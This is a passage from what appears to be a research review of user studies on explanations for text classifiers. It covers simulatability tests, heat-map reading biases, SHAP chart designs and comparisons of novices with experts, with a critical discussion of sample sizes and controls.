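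Too much else differed between the two halves to conclude that experts can use explanations that novices can't. The researchers trained the weaker classifier for abstracts on one narrow topic per subject, such as quantum physics for physics, and the resulting fault may be easier to notice than the effects of too little training. The abstracts also had three possible labels instead of two, so in the tasks where people guessed a label, a confident blind guess would score −0.33 on average, compared with zero for reviews. And only one person answered each question about the abstracts, which makes the scores noisier and rules out any measure of agreement. By the same rough calculation as before, the margin of error on LRP's 0.24, from 50 answers, is about 0.21.

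The two groups don't match the distinction between novices and advanced users either. The graduates were chosen for what they knew about the texts, but this report would count a physicist who has never built a classifier as a novice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the crowd workers lay users but do not report asking whether any of them had studied machine learning. A fair comparison would give novices and advanced users the same texts and the same pair of classifiers.

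## Predicting the classifier's answers before and after seeing explanations

In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, crowd workers guessed a review's label while looking at words chosen to support that label. People can do this well without learning anything about the classifier that would help them with the next review. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a harder test of simulatability, in which people had to predict answers that the explanations did not cover.

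They used two versions of the prediction task. In forward simulation, a person studies examples of the classifier's behaviour and then predicts its answer to a new text. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text and the classifier's answer, then predicts the answer after a few words change. For the invented classifier that labels "not very good" as negative, a forward question might be how it will label "not bad at all", and a counterfactual question might be how it will label "not very good" once "good" becomes "bad". The forward question requires a general idea of how the classifier treats "not", while knowing which words mattered in one phrase may be enough to answer the counterfactual question.

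### Thirty-two students and five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved probabilities. Most probably fell between novices and advanced users. Each student took a screening test on the procedure and on one explanation method. Two students failed, and the researchers excluded another for rushing. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with new data and a new method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

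The sentiment classifier, a neural network trained on sentences from film reviews, labelled 81% of test sentences correctly. A second model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time.

LIME listed five words, or five facts from a census record, with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the same answer. The prototype method showed the training example whose representation inside the network was most similar to that of the text. The decision-boundary method, a counterfactual explanation, changed one word at a time until the answer flipped. A composite display combined all four. The students worked in spreadsheets, which showed LIME's weights as numbers rather than colours, so a heat map of the same scores might have worked better or worse.

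The forward test had four steps:

1. The student studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's answer.
2. The student put the examples away and predicted the model's answers to 16 or 32 new cases.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student put them away and predicted the answers to the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, students saw up to 32 cases, each with its true label, the model's answer and an edited version. They predicted the model's answers to the edited versions, then predicted them again with explanations of its original answers. In both tests, the effect of an explanation was the students' accuracy after seeing it minus their accuracy before.

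### No clear gain on reviews

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the answers on reviews and 71% on census records. The table gives the change in percentage points, with both tests combined and 95% margins of error.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
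| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method clearly helped on reviews, and only LIME clearly helped on census records. When the researchers combined the two kinds of data and analyzed the two tests separately, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 ± 8.6 points, but no method clearly improved forward predictions.

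The review results leave open whether explanations help. LIME's true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. The 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and data, so each figure in the table comes from about four people, who all saw the same cases. Unlike the Berkeley researchers, Hase and Bansal allowed for clustering by person and by case by resampling both when they calculated the margins, but three or four people are too few to show how much people vary.

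The two positive results are also shaky. The paper makes 20 comparisons of accuracy before and after users saw explanations. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one comparison to pass the usual 5% threshold, and two did, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. Still, LIME could plausibly do better on census records, because the same facts, such as education, appear in every record. A weight learned from one record applies to the next, whereas a telling word in one review may not appear in any other.

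Results for individual questions show more clearly when explanations helped. The classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and replacing "sucks" with "bothers" did not change the label. LIME gave "sucks" a weight of only −0.23, and the edit left the positive words "funny" and "moment" in place. Among students using LIME or prototypes, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six after they saw the explanations.

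In another question, the original text was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the classifier's answer switched from positive to negative. LIME had given all five words in its list weights smaller than 0.04, so the list did not indicate that these changes would matter. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after the students saw explanations.

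In Hase and Bansal's study, a program edited reviews by swapping words for similar ones. They acknowledge that the results, such as "vibrant with devoid events", often don't read like real reviews. Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) made their own edits, trying to lower the model's confidence. This lets people test their own ideas, but it makes scores harder to compare because each person answers different questions.

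Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. On reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings did not reliably identify the explanations that helped. The composite display was among the best rated for both kinds of data but did not clearly help with either.

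### Practice can look like understanding

Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement in the second round is "attributable only to the addition of explanations" is too strong. By the second round of the forward test, students had studied the 16 examples twice and had already thought about every question once. They might have improved without any explanations, or done worse because they were tired.

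A control group would repeat every step, including the second look at the examples, but without explanations. The following example uses invented results.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| No explanations | 62% | 67% | +5 |

The effect of the explanations is then the difference between the two changes:

effect = (after − before) with explanations − (after − before) without

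This gives 8 − 5, or 3 points. A study without the control group would have reported 8.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because the control group's change is uncertain too. If both groups are the same size and equally variable, the margin of error grows by a factor of √2, which would turn LIME's ±9.6 on reviews into about ±14. To return to ±9.6, each group would need twice as many people as the original LIME group, or four times as many in total.

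Practice probably doesn't fully explain LIME's gain on census records, because students who saw the composite display practised just as much and improved by only 0.3 points. But the gap between the two methods is about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so this comparison is inconclusive.

A control group also helps account for regression to the mean, where a group that scores unusually low at first tends to score higher the second time, whatever happens in between. Hase and Bansal checked for this effect and found that the largest gains came from groups that started above the average or within 1.15 points of it.

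*CoAX* (2026) describes a prediction study that includes a group without explanations. Its 335 online participants saw either no explanations or one of two types, and all went through the same training, feedback and testing. Participants had a one-in-seven chance of being randomly assigned to the group without explanations, so it had only about 48 people, which limits the precision of every comparison with it. The researchers also excluded 165 of the original 500 people, a third, for failing a comprehension test, so a study of novices should plan for similar losses.

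### Explanations that give away the answer

LIME's display included an estimate of the model's output, so anyone asked to predict the model's answer for that same text could read it off the display. Hase and Bansal point out that several earlier studies, including Nguyen's with film reviews, had people predict the model's answers for texts while looking at the explanations of those same texts.

Taking the explanations away before the test solves this problem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a study in which participants saw heat maps laid over graphs during training but not during the test. The researchers built the simulated AI, so they knew which part of each graph decided the AI's answer. Different participants saw heat maps that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A sentiment study could vary the accuracy of its heat maps in the same way to find out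 whether people struggle with heat maps in general or only with inaccurate ones.

One drawback of removing the explanations is that some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned, whereas a developer at work can keep the heat map open. The counterfactual test is closer to a developer's situation because the explanation of the original text stays on the screen while users predict the classifier's answer for the edited text.

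Written explanations are harder to evaluate, because a good reason for an answer usually reveals the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction for studies in which a language model does the predicting. An explanation leaks if the predictor can name the answer from the explanation alone. About 85% of human-written explanations leaked in one dataset and about 97% in another. The correction calculates the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averages the two gains with equal weight.

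Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten raise it by 2 points. The ordinary average is (0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 2), or 27.2 points. The adjusted figure is (30 + 2) / 2, or 16 points. I would also report the two gains separately, because the adjusted figure alone doesn't show that the explanations that didn't leak raised accuracy by only 2 points.

### Judging the review instead of the classifier

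A novice can also score well by ignoring the explanations and judging the review's sentiment. Hase and Bansal's sentiment classifier was right 81% of the time, so a novice who always recognized the true sentiment would predict 81% of its answers on ordinary reviews without learning anything about the classifier. Explanations could then improve the score only a little.

To keep students from scoring well just by judging the sentiment themselves, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, with positive and negative cases equally common in each half. A student who judged the sentiment perfectly would score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the model's answer half the time, so repeating the original answer also earned 50%. The screening test checked that students knew the cases were balanced.

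A balanced score doesn't measure how well someone would predict the classifier in everyday use. Suppose a student predicts 75% of the answers when the classifier is right and 50% when it is wrong. The balanced score is 62.5%, about where the real students started on reviews. On ordinary reviews, where the classifier is right 81% of the time, the same student would score (0.81 × 75) + (0.19 × 50), or about 70%. Someone who just judges the sentiment would do better, at 81%. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect answers, and accuracy on the incorrect ones matters more for debugging.

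### When language models explain themselves

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large language model's explanations of its own answers help predict its other answers. They turned seven datasets into short written cases, such as a description of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked 18 models for a decision and an explanation. Five language models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them.

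Raw gains are hard to compare when some tests are easier than others. If people already predict 95% of the answers, an explanation can add at most 5 points, which is a ceiling effect. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A rise from 60% to 70% and a rise from 80% to 85% both give 0.25, since each removes a quarter of the errors. By this measure, the models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. The measure becomes erratic when initial accuracy is close to 100%, because it divides by a very small number.

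The researchers also replaced the explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer, and these helped nearly as much. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, their own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and other models' explanations removed 31.7%. The difference was smaller for the other four families of models. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply, and the rest was specific to the model that had made the decision. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations did harm, leaving all five predictors with the wrong answer.

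People gained much less in Hong and Roth's (2026) *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, a normalised gain of about 5%. Yet the students' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so practice could account for the small gain in accuracy.

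*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), by the same two researchers, compared written reasons with feature attributions put into words. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and another predicted their answers to further questions about the same passages. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
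|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| A reason written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model to read smoothly | about 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to +1 |

The poor result in the bottom row is a harsh comparison for heat maps, because that explanation named the word on its own, while a heat map shows each word in its sentence. One model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, so much of the benefit came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage.

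### Language models in place of participants

Language models predicted the classifier's answers in two of these three studies. They are cheaper than human participants and always available, which makes them attractive for piloting a user study. Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to two language models as well as to the students. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, about 15 for the stronger one, and 2 for the students.

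Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Students had to answer every question, but the models could decline, and declining counted as wrong. In one condition, the weaker model attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random on the rest, its overall accuracy would have risen by about 16 points instead of 33. Each question had two possible answers, and the two models' predictions matched the students' only about 60% of the time.

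A more basic problem with sentiment is that language models can bypass the explanation and classify the text themselves, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They gave the models examples of a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its answers to new texts. On IMDB film reviews, the predictions matched the review's true label almost 100% of the time, whatever explanations the models had seen. Because the classifier was wrong on half of the test reviews, such predictions can score only about 50% at matching its answers. Telling the models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

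High scores can be just as misleading. On several other datasets, models scored above 70% when given only the task and the names of the labels. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes, even if they matched every correct answer. Perhaps the same texts were difficult for both these models and the classifiers.

Hiding the label names doesn't fix the problem. Replacing them with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on stopped the models from just solving the task, but it meant an explanation could score well by revealing which label was which. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that did little more than name the class, and it beat all the real methods of the same type.

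These simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Stronger models may follow instructions better, but they are also better at judging reviews, so they could take the same shortcut. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports a related problem with larger models. It used 14 models in place of people in five published studies of explanations. In a text task about people's professions, the models did so well unaided that explanations could improve their performance little, and the paper excludes that task from its main results.

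Kenny and colleagues had more success elsewhere. The models often ranked explanations in roughly the same order as people had, with an average rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means the same order. But three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three has a 50% chance of correlating positively with people's ranking. The agreement was also fragile when people's results differed little between conditions. On film reviews, Hase and Bansal's estimates for the five methods were within 6 points of one another, so a simulated ranking of those methods would deserve little trust.

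A pilot on simulated participants could therefore lead researchers to abandon a heat map that helps people, because the models never used it, or to adopt one that merely reveals the label. It can't show whether the test is too easy for novices, since a language model may do well on every review. It also can't show how many people the main study needs, because that depends on how much people differ, which repeated runs of one model don't measure.

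Simulated participants can still help researchers find flaws in the materials. Researchers can show a language model the explanations without the texts and count how often it names the classifier's answer. They can also look for questions that people might misread. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives a draft study to 50 simulated people with different backgrounds and checks their reasoning for signs of confusion. In one survey, it flagged a question about how often people came across AI-generated content, because the answers would also depend on how well people recognized it. In a prediction study, the tool might show that some participants read "Is this review positive or negative?" as a request for their own opinion. The researchers can then ask what the classifier will answer instead, and test the new wording on a few real people.

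## How lay readers interpret highlighted words in reviews

Prediction tests like Hase and Bansal's rely on people reading the display correctly. Novices who misread the colours of a heat map will predict badly even if the scores behind the colours are good. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read such displays by colouring the words of short reviews and asking how important particular words had been to the model. The answers depended on other factors as well as the colours.

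### Rating one word at a time

In the main experiment, 50 crowd workers each saw the same 150 sentences from English online reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don." The words had backgrounds ranging from white to deep red, and a redder background was meant to show that the word had more influence on the model's judgement of the sentiment. Workers rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings.

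The researchers chose the colours at random instead of using a model, with a new set for every participant, so a word's colour had no connection with its length or meaning. Someone who went only by colour would, on average, give long and short words in the same shade of red the same rating, so if long words got higher ratings, their length must have influenced people.

Nobody can say whether a medium red deserves a 4 or a 5, so Schuff and colleagues had no correct ratings to compare with. They looked for unwanted influences instead, using an ordinal generalized additive mixed model:

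underlying rating = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

The software estimates the shape of each curve f from the data, so the effect of word length, for example, can rise and then fall. The last two terms allow for people who rate everything highly and for unusual sentences. Cut-off points convert the underlying rating into a whole number from 1 to 7. If people based their ratings only on colour, every curve except the first would be flat.

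### Length, order and opinion

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the heat map as intended. But several other factors also affected their ratings, and two further experiments found some of the same distortions. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences, supposedly for a fact-checking model. In the other, 60 people rated words in English reviews whose colours came from Integrated Gradients scores for a real sentiment classifier. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect with an ordinary heat map.

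| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| The word's own sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Capital letters and grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which could explain the rise but not the fall. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people started cautiously to leave room for more extreme cases. In the German experiment, ratings levelled off about halfway through.

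Participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral ones of the same colour. They seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words they would have used themselves. One person gave a full stop only a 3, although it was red, because they could not see why it would be important.

This may not be a misreading, since a person who knows that the scores can be wrong might reasonably discount a red full stop. But if a classifier really does rely on full stops, it has a fault, and a developer who discounts the colour will miss it. Word length and the number of sentences already seen give no reason to doubt a score, so their influence can't be justified in the same way.

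Some of the distortions were small. In the German experiment, a capital letter at the start of a word raised its underlying rating by 0.41, between a fifth and a third of a step on the seven-point scale (steps ranged from 1.3 to 2.1). An effect of that size would rarely stop readers from picking out the darkest word in a sentence, but it could reverse how they rank two words with similar colours.

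Ratings varied much more between people than between sentences. Some people gave higher ratings throughout, and some responded more strongly to colour, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. In the first experiment, individual sentences made almost no difference once the statistical model had accounted for the other factors. In the Berkeley task, by contrast, an easy pair of sentences could help everyone.

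Schuff and colleagues used a single colour and asked only about importance. Readers of a map with red and green words must also keep track of the direction of each word's effect, and these experiments did not test how well they do that.

### Adjusted colours and bars

The researchers tried two remedies. The first used the statistical model from the English experiment to adjust the colours in advance. For each word, a program calculated:

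bias = predicted rating in this sentence − predicted rating for the same score in a neutral context

The program made a word paler if its bias was positive and redder if its bias was negative. It went through the sentence repeatedly because changing one word's colour changes how the others rank. The second remedy replaced the colours with a bar chart in which every word's bar had the same width and maximum height.

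The 60 people in the third experiment each saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with bars. The bars removed the effect of word length. This supports the idea that the coloured area had misled people, since the words still varied in length but the bars were all equally wide.

Adjusted colours did less well, replacing the word-length distortion with a different one. Schuff and colleagues report that the adjustment removed the gradual rise in ratings, but with ordinary colours this rise was not statistically significant in this experiment, so there may have been little to remove. Most of the other distortions remained under both remedies. Before the trial, the program had predicted that its adjustment would remove 94.9% of the bias in "Great people!", so researchers should test such predictions on people before relying on them.

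Bars also lowered ratings overall by roughly a third to a half of a step, while adjusted colours raised them by more than half a step. These shifts make it hard to compare a rating of 5 for a bar with a rating of 5 for a colour, though neither shift is an error.

People may not want bars even if they are easier to read accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical specialists to sort 200 research articles each by type of study. The display marked important words with a coloured background, darker text or a bar underneath. For articles they were sorting as systematic reviews, the specialists rated how helpful the marked words were at 2.58 out of 5 with coloured backgrounds and 1.75 with bars. They also found bars the most frustrating. Carvallo and colleagues did not test whether the specialists read bars more accurately,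 and with five people the results may reflect individual taste.

Bar charts are also hard to fit on a screen when the text is long. Schuff and colleagues left out unusually long sentences, so their bars fitted easily, but a 150-word product review would need 150 bars. Charting only the top few words would save space but separate them from their sentences.

### Neighbouring words

The colour of one word can also affect how people judge the next. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP, which takes the difference between a model's output for one input and its average output, and divides it among the parts of that input.

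The researchers distinguished word pairs that form a phrase, such as "New York", from words that are merely adjacent. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. A word seemed less important beside a strongly coloured neighbour that was not part of the same phrase, much as a grey square looks paler beside a black one. If the same happens in reviews, a deep red "highly" would make "recommend" seem more important.

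With SHAP scores, however, the clearest effects within phrases came from the word on the right, not the left. Neighbouring words seem to matter, but the evidence doesn't support a simple rule for correcting their influence. Both groups showed effects of word length and of sentences already seen. The effect of sentence length did not reappear with random colours, so I would give it less weight.

Colouring whole phrases might avoid some of these problems, because "New York" would have one colour. But it would hide any real difference between the two words' scores, and readers would have to understand how the tool chose its phrases.

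### Plain bars and more elaborate charts

Designers sometimes add detail to a chart to show how the scores combine. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. They ran two experiments using predictions of house prices, with 267 people passing the attention checks in the first and 279 in the second. All the charts showed how far facts such as the number of rooms or the local crime rate had raised or lowered the predicted price.

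The bar chart gave each fact its own bar. The waterfall plot started at the average predicted price and began each bar where the previous one had ended, so the last bar ended at the prediction. The force plot put all the bars in one line, where the bars for facts that raised the price met the bars for facts that lowered it. Each participant used two of the three charts and answered nine questions with each. The questions asked which facts mattered most, whether a fact had raised or lowered the price, and how several facts together had affected it.

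I calculate from the first experiment's fitted model that a typical participant answered the easiest type of question correctly 87% of the time with bars, 88% with a waterfall plot and 77% with a force plot. Waterfall plots showed no advantage among people using their first chart, even on questions about the combined effects they were designed to show. They did slightly better than bars on some questions when people saw them second. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots for the second experiment made little difference.

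These results did not depend much on people's experience with charts, their thinking skills or their knowledge of AI. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers. Participants rated their own knowledge, though, and the researchers did not recruit people who build models, so this is weak evidence about advanced users.

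When asked what would happen to the predicted price if one of the facts increased, 91% of participants made a more serious mistake. They expected the price to rise or fall in line with that fact's score, but SHAP scores don't show how a prediction would change. A house may get a negative score for rooms because it has fewer than average, yet adding a room would probably raise its predicted price. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense about houses. Readers could make the same mistake with a heat map of a review, since replacing a deep red word won't necessarily change the label.

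Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler than waterfall plots and did about as well. This recommendation applies only partly to sentiment, because the study did not test heat maps and because every house in it had the same 12 facts, while each review has different words.

### Why "problems" counts as praise

A novice who reads every colour correctly can still be baffled by the result. Qu and colleagues studied surprising words that can have this effect, such as "problems". A strange association can arise by accident, when a word appears in a few reviews of one kind, but the researchers were interested in associations that also hold in new reviews because of how people write. For example, "fit" points to a negative review of a car part because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Minutes" is positive for car products,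 which reviewers describe installing "in 5 minutes", and negative for pet products, which they describe breaking within minutes.

To find paradoxical words, the researchers took the 200 strongest positive and 200 strongest negative words for each of five product categories. They then used BART, a language model, to estimate how likely each word was to convey a positive sentiment in that category. They counted a word as paradoxical if the classifier treated it as positive but BART gave it a probability below 0.2, or if the classifier treated it as negative but BART gave it a probability above 0.8. They also used words with probabilities in between, which seem neither positive nor negative.

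BART predicted people's intuitions well. Five participants judged each of 600 words, and the correlation between their judgements and BART's outputs was 0.91. Researchers could use a similar check to find the parts of a heat map that need further explanation.

In the main part of the study, each of the 300 participants judged four words. They decided whether each word pointed to a positive or negative review, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group had no tool, and the others had one or two of these:

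- a pie chart of the positive and negative reviews containing the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative example reviews
- common phrases from each kind of review, such as "no more problems" and "problems since"

People with no tool got a word's direction right only half the time and its use by the model right a quarter of the time. Getting its use right required both the correct direction and a "yes" to the question about strong evidence, so guessing would also produce a quarter. The table shows which tools led to significantly better results than having none.

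| Tool | Direction of the word | Use by the model | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the phrases with the pie chart improved all three measures. The ranking is less certain than this suggests, because the researchers compared each tool only with no tool, not with the other tools. One result marked "No" also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

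The results for the phrases alone are the most encouraging. Unlike the pie chart, the phrases appeared for both sentiments without counts, so people had to work out which use was more typical. They got this right more often than people with no tool.

Another strength of the study is that its main part used 200 words, each appearing once in every condition, so a few easy words could not decide the result. One weakness is that the correct answer about strong evidence was always "yes", so anything that made people more inclined to agree with the AI would have raised their scores. Including some words that the classifier barely used would have exposed this effect.

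Every tool except the pie chart made people take longer to judge a word's direction. Across all the questions about a word, only the example reviews shown alone slowed people significantly. The two combinations improved ratings of understanding, helpfulness, trust and usability. No tool made people more confident in their answers, including the tools that made them more accurate.

### Correct accounts and plausible stories

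The lists of situations did not measure knowledge of the classifier. Qu and colleagues counted a situation as valid if it was relevant to product reviews, contained the word and matched the sentiment the participant had chosen. Someone who wrongly chose "negative" for "problems" could therefore get credit for "problems with the zip". Participants could also see the phrases or reviews while writing their lists, so some may have copied them.

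The phrase "no more problems" correctly explains why "problems" is common in positive reviews, but this explanation can still mislead participants about the classifier. The classifier did not treat the phrase as a unit. It gave each word a fixed weight and ignored very common words, and standard lists of these include "no" and "more". "Problems" therefore pushes the classifier towards positive in "constant problems" just as it does in "no more problems", if the rest of the review is the same. A participant who understood only why the word is common in positive reviews would expect "constant problems" to push the classifier towards negative.

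Qu and colleagues cite the experiment with random colours as evidence that people invent wrong reasons for highlighted words. The comments that Schuff and colleagues published support a weaker claim. Many participants described how they compared shades, and others mixed the colours with their own opinions. A few made up a story about the model. One explained a low rating for a surname by suggesting that the AI "probably didn't even notice the last name". The researchers had not asked for reasons, so the comments can't show how common such stories are.

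People prefer written reasons to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews, then told a language model to give reasons of that kind. One explanation noted that a reviewer had called the same product a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The 166 participants compared such explanations with highlighted words on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured the written reasons. The averages were 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust.

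The researchers prompted the language model to make its own judgment of the review and justify it. In a second prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The model's reasons were not tied to the word scores of the separate classifier behind the highlights, and the researchers did not check whether the reasons were faithful to any model. This may be acceptable if the aim is to help shoppers think about a review, but it would be a poor way to find out what a classifier has learned, because the explanation could mention contradictory gifts while the classifier relied on punctuation.

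People's scores for satisfaction, trust, understanding and help with decisions were correlated at 0.92 or more, so they measured little more than one general opinion and could not have revealed the difference.

Asking people to predict an AI's decisions may not reveal whether they understand how it makes them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that some participants accurately predicted a simulated AI's decisions but described the wrong pattern when asked how it made them. They had completed a comprehension check before starting. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with accurate predictions only in the group whose heat maps were fully correct.

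People can misread a display, so researchers should test whether participants can read it before testing whether they learn about the model from it. The reading test should include colours that conflict with common sense. In an ordinary heat map of "The food was terrible", the darkest word is probably "terrible", and a participant can name it without looking at the colours. If "the" is dark and "terrible" is pale, researchers can tell from the answer whether the participant is reading the display or judging the review.

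The later test needs cases where the model behaves differently from what a plausible story would predict. For Qu and colleagues' classifier, researchers could ask participants how adding "problems" to a complaint changes the probability of a positive label. Participants who say it falls have a reasonable account of how people write, but only those who say it rises have learned how the classifier uses the word.

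## Studies that put novices and experts before the same tool

An engineer who knows how Qu and colleagues' classifier weighs words can work out without a display what adding "problems" to a complaint will do, but a novice would have to learn this from the display. The same tool can therefore affect the two groups differently, and researchers have to test it with both to find out how.

*Exploring Subjective Notions of Explainability through Counterfactual Visualization of Sentiment Analysis* (Crisan, Butters and Zoe, 2024) came closest to putting novices and experts before the same sentiment tool. The researchers interviewed ten people about counterfactual explanations of a sentiment analysis that used a large language model. Some participants specialised in language processing, machine learning or ethics, and others knew a particular subject area. Using concrete examples, the researchers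 explored how the explanations and their visual design affected participants' views of whether the model was correct, fair and trustworthy.

Participants compared the model's answers with their expectations. They also struggled with what they meant by "explainability", and their cultures and backgrounds influenced this. Crisan and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals reveal such frictions but don't necessarily resolve them. For example, a hypothetical classifier might label "That gig was sick" as negative and "That gig was great" as positive. The pair shows that the label depends on "sick". Readers who use the word as praise will call the first label wrong, and perhaps unfair, while others will find it reasonable, and the counterfactual can't settle the disagreement.

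Crisan and colleagues call the study a preliminary pilot. All ten participants used or worked with AI in their daily jobs, so none were complete newcomers. Some may still have been novices, since people can use AI without training in it.

Ten interviews are useful for collecting reactions but too few to estimate how common each one is. If one person in five would raise a particular objection, the chance of hearing it at least once is 89% in ten interviews (1 − 0.8¹⁰) but only 67% in a group of five. If nobody in a group of five raises an objection, as many as 45% of people like them might still hold it (the upper 95% confidence limit).

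### Nine sessions with a debugging tool

Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) sorted the participants in their *explAIner* study by expertise from the start. Their tool adds explanations such as LIME to TensorBoard, a dashboard for inspecting neural networks, and recommends changes to the network. In the paper's example, a network misclassifies a handwritten seven, and the tool recommends adding convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. After the change, the heat maps highlight the relevant parts of the digit.

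Nine people each spent about an hour with the tool and a member of the research team. They thought aloud as they tried to understand, diagnose and improve networks that classify handwritten digits. Two were "model novices", two were "model users" who had analysed linguistic data but never used deep learning, and five were developers, three of them students.

The developers paid more attention to numerical settings and code than the others, and valued the diagnosis stage more. The tool could save a record of each person's steps. Developers wanted to use this record to exchange findings with colleagues, while novices and users wanted to use it to justify a model. These differences are plausible, but each group had only two people, so one talkative participant could have produced any of them.

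About half of the participants thought the tool too complex for beginners. Most of them were not beginners themselves, and even the two novices were doctoral students with a computer science background and basic knowledge of machine learning. Someone with no training would probably have found it even harder.

The developers suggested changes to the tool rather than ways to improve a classifier. They asked for a simpler picture of the network, a way to compare models side by side, and snippets of code. This feedback suited Spinner and colleagues, who wanted to improve their system, but the researchers do not report whether anyone found a real fault in a network or made one more accurate.

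### Ten novices and ten experts

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared ten novices with ten experts on DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Participants first trained a sentiment classifier on tweets, but the explanations they went on to study were for a different model, which predicted whether customers would leave a company. They used three kinds of chart:

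- Permutation feature importance shuffles one fact, such as age, among all the customers and measures how much worse the model performs.
- A partial dependence plot shows how the predicted probability changes as one fact changes.
- KernelSHAP scores each fact's contribution to the prediction for one customer.

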